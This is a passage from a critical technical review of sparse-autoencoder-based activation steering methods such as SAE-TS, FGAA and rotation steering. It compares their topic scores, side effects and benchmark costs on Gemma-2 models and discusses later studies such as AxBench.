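Chalnev and colleagues present SAE-TS as a way to target chosen features "while minimizing unintended side effects". Their evidence that it limits side effects is the coherence score. They describe this score as a check on whether the model keeps its general capabilities, but they instruct the judge to rate only coherence and grammar. A vector meant to make the model talk about weddings could also make it angrier, more religious or worse at arithmetic and still get the top score, as long as its 32-token outputs were coherent and grammatical.

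Yang and colleagues found that steering can make a model's responses worse in other ways while barely reducing their fluency. They tested 23 methods, not including SAE-TS, on instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models, again with gpt-4o-mini as the judge of the writing. On the 2B model, A-PSR, one of the most effective methods, raised the grade for expressing the target concept by 1.31 on a scale from 0 to 2. Fluency fell by only 0.07, but the grade for addressing the user's instruction fell by 0.48. With another method, LoReFT, these two grades fell by 0.04 and 0.42. Judged by fluency alone, both methods would have seemed nearly harmless. Yang and colleagues also measured knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks, and found that the ranking of methods varied from one measure to another.

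Soo and colleagues ran knowledge benchmarks on Gemma-2-2B with vectors for three of the nine topics. Scores under every steering method fell sharply between scales of 50 and 150. The best scale for London is in the middle of that range, so steering toward London with SAE-TS at that scale may also lower benchmark scores.

Chalnev and colleagues do not report how many features other than the target each vector changed. They could have measured this for the SAE-TS, CAA and decoder vectors on each topic with the tool they already had. A fair comparison would use scales at which each vector raises the target by the same amount, because a vector with little effect overall will also have few side effects. Duan deals with this problem by counting the later features that move by more than 0.05 and dividing that count by the overall size of the change in the model's next-word scores. Someone would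 also have to decide which features belong to the topic, because a plain count would penalise a wedding vector for raising the marriage feature, which few people would call a side effect.

The other missing number is the effect approximator's error on vectors outside its training data. To get it, one would hold back a few thousand of the 50,000 measured vectors, fit the map to the rest and compare the predicted effects with the observed ones. An average error across all features would not be very informative, since most features hardly respond to most vectors and a map that predicted no change for them would look accurate. A separate error for each feature would be more useful because it would show which columns of M capture a real signal, and so which of the 16,384 features SAE-TS has much chance of targeting.

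## Do the results hold in wider tests and with better-chosen targets?

Soo and colleagues repeated the nine-topic comparison in 2025 and got nearly the same averages for SAE-TS. It scored 0.3650 on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.3600 originally, and 0.3467 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.3376. Its lead over CAA was 0.145 on the 2B model, almost exactly as before, and 0.074 on the 9B model, where it again beat CAA on the same four topics (French, London, praise and weddings).

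The corrected scores are therefore probably sound, but the rerun is weak evidence that SAE-TS works in other settings. Soo and colleagues kept the same topics, layer, opening words and judge. They also reused the effect approximators, so any quirk in the original measurements would affect both sets of results.

In the rerun, two of the methods happened to use the same vector for anger on 9B but scored 0.2116 and 0.2356, a difference due to noise.

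### What steering costs at useful scales

Soo and colleagues also measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. They tested Gemma-2-2B on 100 web documents while steering it with vectors for all nine topics. With every method, perplexity began to climb sharply at a scale of about 40. Some increase is natural even when steering works well, because a model steered towards weddings should assign lower probability to ordinary web pages.

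The knowledge benchmarks are a cleaner test, and scores on them dropped steeply above a scale of 50. On MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, scores fell to nearly zero at high scales. Guessing would give 25% on its four-option questions, so the model had presumably stopped giving usable answers. At low scales, scores on the harder MMLU-Pro rose slightly under SAE-TS, CAA and decoder vectors. Soo and colleagues suggest that a little noise may help the model, but they used only ten questions per category, so chance explains the rise at least as well.

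Like the vector for London, Soo and colleagues' own vector for love works best at a scale above 50, in its case 80. Anyone who needs the model's knowledge intact would have to steer at a lower scale and accept a weaker effect than the published averages suggest.

The coherence grade may not reflect this drawback. With the correction −Mb alone, the grade was highest at a scale of 60, which is past the bend in the perplexity curves.

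### When the SAE has no feature for the concept

Chalnev and colleagues targeted London on Gemma-2-9B by mixing three features, which stood for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom. The mix scored 0.3135, well below the 0.5380 that a dedicated feature scored on Gemma-2-2B, although the change of model may explain some of the drop. It still scored well above SAE feature steering (0.1118) and CAA (0.0656), so SAE-TS can work with an imperfect target.

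A concept can lack its own feature either because it is so rare that only a very large SAE learns it, or because the SAE divides it among several narrower features, which researchers call feature splitting. A larger SAE helps with rare concepts but can split common ones further.

Chalnev and colleagues' proposed solution, rotation steering, can use a feature from any SAE trained on the same layer, without measuring that feature's effects. It finds the rotation that best lines up the decoder vectors of the measuring SAE with the columns of M, then applies this rotation to the new feature's decoder vector. The calculation is

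C = M W_dec = UΣVᵀ, R = UVᵀ

The rows of W_dec are the decoder vectors. The singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ splits C into a rotation, a stretch Σ and another rotation (either rotation may include a reflection). Leaving out Σ gives R, the rotation that maximises the sum of M_i · (R d_i) over all features. For a new decoder vector d, the steering vector is Rd, rescaled to length 1, with the usual −Mb correction. The paper prints Rd as dR, which would apply the reverse rotation to a row vector, so a transpose seems to be missing.

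A rotation preserves angles, so features with similar decoder vectors always get similar steering vectors. It can correct a mismatch between decoder vectors and their effects only insofar as many features share that mismatch. On 2B, rotation steering averaged 0.3115, below SAE-TS, but it did better on four topics: anger, conspiracy, French and wanting to die. Its lower average is due entirely to London and Christian evangelism, whose decoder vectors steer badly and which the rotation did not fully fix. The rotation did fix French, raising the score from 0.0589 with the decoder vector to 0.3724.

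All nine topics already had measured features, so these scores don't test the situation rotation steering is meant for. A direct test would be to find a dedicated London feature in a larger SAE for Gemma-2-9B, rotate its decoder vector and compare the result with the three-feature mix.

### Targeting several features at once

Soo and colleagues choose the target from example texts instead of feature labels. Their method, Feature Guided Activation Additions (FGAA), starts with texts that show the desired behaviour and texts that don't. For love, they used ten affectionate sentences and ten hostile or indifferent ones. They encode both sets with the SAE and subtract the average activations of the second set from those of the first. They discard features that are active on more than 1% of tokens and features that respond most strongly to the start-of-text marker. The few largest positive differences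 that remain form the list t of desired changes, and Mt replaces M_j in the SAE-TS formula.

The table compares the Gemma-2-2B scores by topic. The two middle columns come from Chalnev and colleagues' test and the last two from the rerun.

| Topic | SAE-TS, original | Rotation steering | SAE-TS, rerun | FGAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.2424 | 0.2460 | 0.2642 | 0.3220 |
| Christian evangelism | 0.3302 | 0.0870 | 0.3548 | 0.4815 |
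| Conspiracy | 0.3729 | 0.4074 | 0.3356 | 0.3733 |
| French | 0.3186 | 0.3724 | 0.3035 | 0.3909 |
| London | 0.5380 | 0.2745 | 0.5570 | 0.5185 |
| Love | 0.4234 | 0.3851 | 0.4316 | 0.5798 |
| Praise | 0.2842 | 0.2833 | 0.2679 | 0.5914 |
| Wanting to die | 0.1870 | 0.2167 | 0.2198 | 0.3642 |
| Weddings | 0.5432 | 0.5313 | 0.5506 | 0.6101 |
| Average | 0.3600 | 0.3115 | 0.3650 | 0.4702 |

In the rerun, FGAA was the best method on every topic except London. Its advantage was smaller on Gemma-2-9B, where it averaged 0.3979 against 0.3467 for SAE-TS. On that model, FGAA was best on four topics and CAA on three, and the topic "love" alone accounted for more than half of FGAA's total gain over SAE-TS.

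Part of the lead may come from tuning. Soo and colleagues tried targeting between one and eight features for each topic, with 30 completions per setting, and kept the number that scored best, while SAE-TS used a single hand-picked feature. A fairer comparison would let SAE-TS choose the best of eight candidate features. Still, the gain on praise, from 0.2679 to 0.5914, is large enough to suggest that the hand-picked feature was a poor target for it.

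The automatic selection also includes some features with no obvious link to the target. For praise, the feature with the largest difference is for sentence openings and the fifth is for mathematical notation, though others are for encouragement and admiration.

The FGAA and SAE-TS vectors are very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89 on 2B and 0.93 on 9B. Soo and colleagues suggest that the methods independently converge on similar solutions, but both methods use the same matrix M and subtract the same correction. The shared correction alone would give the final vectors a similarity of 0.5 if their target parts were at right angles to the correction and to each other. If the target parts are at right angles only to the correction, a final similarity of 0.89 means that they have a similarity of about 0.78 to each other. For praise, where the final similarity is 0.77, the target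 parts have a similarity of about 0.53 under the same assumption.

Soo and colleagues also report that dividing t by the sum of its entries gives better vectors than dividing it by its length, and they are unsure why. But the formula rescales Mt to length 1, so the size of t cancels out and both should give identical vectors. Either the code differs from the formula or the apparent improvement was noise.

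They also tried suppressing the features with the largest negative differences. This often made steering worse, so they dropped it. Their explanation is that texts showing a concept have a lot in common, while texts without it can be about anything, so the negative features cover unrelated subjects that the model may need to write coherently. The pseudoinverse also did badly when it was used to control features other than the target, though perhaps for a different reason.

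Feature splitting suggests another way to choose several targets. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) start with the features that best separate positive from negative examples, then add features with similar decoder vectors. On Gemma-2-2B, this raised success rates in all twelve combinations of task and selection method, but mostly by less than two percentage points. They did not test SAE-TS, for which it might work better to look for neighbours with similar steering effects. In an early experiment by Chalnev and colleagues, comparing steering effects found more wedding-related features than comparing decoder vectors.

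### Features that detect a concept and features that produce it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE steering much more broadly. It compared steering methods on instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models, using 500 concepts at each of four layers. The models answered ordinary instructions while being steered towards a concept. Another model graded the answers on the same three criteria as in the Eiffel Tower experiment, and the harmonic mean of the three grades gave a score from 0 to 2. Wu and colleagues chose each method's scale on half of the instructions and reported its score on the other half, which is stricter than taking the best score over all scales.

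Prompting averaged 0.894, and LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains only small additional weight matrices, averaged 0.615. A difference-of-means vector, built much like CAA, averaged 0.239, and SAE feature steering averaged only 0.165. The concepts came from the labels of the SAE's own features, so every concept had a feature that supposedly represented it. Poor labels may partly explain SAE steering's low score, since they were generated automatically and tend to describe individual words instead of broader ideas. But choosing the feature that best detected the concept in labelled examples lowered the average slightly, to 0.157.

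Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offer an explanation that distinguishes input features, which detect a pattern in the text, from output features, which make the model produce particular words. One of their examples is a layer-8 feature that is active on the word "primary". Steering with it makes the model repeat "school", as though the previous word were "primary". Steering with a layer-22 feature for hair, by contrast, makes the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair. The month feature that produces years behaves much like the "primary" feature.

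To find output features, Arad and colleagues first project a feature's decoder vector onto the model's vocabulary, which gives the 20 words that the feature should promote most. They then strongly amplify the feature while the model reads the neutral opening "In my experience," and check whether any of these words has become a likely continuation. The output score is the increase in

(1 − r/|V|) p

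where p is the probability of the highest-ranked of the 20 words, r is its rank and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. This takes one run of the model per feature, far less than measuring a vector's effects on generated text.

Arad and colleagues repeated the AxBench test on Gemma-2-9B and kept only features with high output scores. The table gives their results beside those of Wu and colleagues.

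| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (Wu and colleagues) | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (Wu and colleagues) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| SAE feature steering (Wu and colleagues) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature steering, all features (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE feature steering, output score at least 0.1 (Arad and colleagues) | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe comes from comparing their filtered score with Wu and colleagues' figure. Their own unfiltered scores were already higher than that figure, perhaps because they sampled different instructions. Relative to those unfiltered scores, the improvement was about 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. The result shows that a quick test can identify good steering features, but filtering discards the concepts whose features steer badly, so it doesn't help someone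 who wants one of those concepts. SAE-TS may be more useful for them because it can look for a different vector when the decoder vector fails, as it did for London.

The May 2026 study *Steering LLMs?* matched SAE features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Steering with the best matches came close to AxBench's LoRA score for several sites, though it still scored below prompting. The output score contributed only modestly to this result. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, so some of the gain probably reflects simpler labels.

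None of these three studies tested SAE-TS, although Wu and colleagues cite it. All three steer along a feature's own decoder vector, so neither the poor AxBench scores nor the later improvements apply directly to SAE-TS. Testing it on AxBench would require new measurements, because the released approximators cover only layer 12, which AxBench does not include.

The original SAE-TS tests may have put the baseline, SAE feature steering, at a disadvantage because they steered at layer 12, which is in the first half of both Gemma models. Arad and colleagues found that output scores are close to zero for most features in the first half of the network and rise in the last third. The gap between SAE feature steering and SAE-TS might therefore be smaller at a later layer.

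### Can one vector work in every context?

SAE-TS adds the same vector at every token, whatever the model is writing. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* that a single feature's effect usually depends on context. They removed one feature at a time at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, in up to 64 contexts, and recorded how the model's next-token scores changed. Features with one consistent direction of effect were very rare. Among features involved in recalling a city's country, they found 5 of 7,715 in one type of SAE, 14 of 1,167 in another and 6 of 1,750 in a third.

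This is only indirect evidence about SAE-TS, which adds a vector and doesn't need its effects to be as consistent. For example, a wedding vector works if the text turns to weddings, whichever word comes next. But the approximator learns from averages over open-ended text, which could hide large differences between contexts, so a vector that works after "I think" may work less well when the model is answering a question.

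In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found that prompting changes the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others. They trained a steering method to imitate this pattern, and it outperformed existing activation steering methods on three benchmarks. SAE-TS could use the same idea by keeping its direction and varying the scale from token to token.

SAE-based steering can make a chat model's answers less accurate and less coherent. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that selects SAE features and their strengths from a plain-language request. Two Llama models answered 171 MMLU questions while being steered towards 14 behaviours, such as being humorous or authoritative. On the 8B model, Auto Steer produced the requested behaviour somewhat more strongly than a simple prompt did (3.34 against 2.98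 on a five-point scale). But accuracy was 46% with Auto Steer and 66% with the prompt, and coherence was 2.24 against 4.62. The accuracy gap was smaller on the 70B model, at 73% against 87%.

Auto Steer works differently from SAE-TS, and gentler settings might have done less harm. The experiment is still a good template for testing SAE-TS because it measures behaviour and accuracy in the same answers, whereas Soo and colleagues measured topic scores and benchmark scores separately.

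A narrower study had better results with chat models. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-IT towards seven kinds of question, such as questions about causes or alternatives. Morise's method predicts a vector's effects from the SAE's weights and activation statistics, without generating steered text. On the Gemma model, it beat prompting for five of the seven kinds while keeping the average grade for fluency and format at or above 4.9 out of 5. SAE-based steering can therefore work on a chat model without obvious damage to the writing, at least for a simple task, although Morise's main experiments did not include SAE-TS.

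Chalnev and colleagues proposed testing SAE-TS next on chat models, safety-relevant targets and models outside the Gemma family. Soo and colleagues suggested trying FGAA on sycophancy, hallucination and refusal. None of these later studies reports such a test of SAE-TS.
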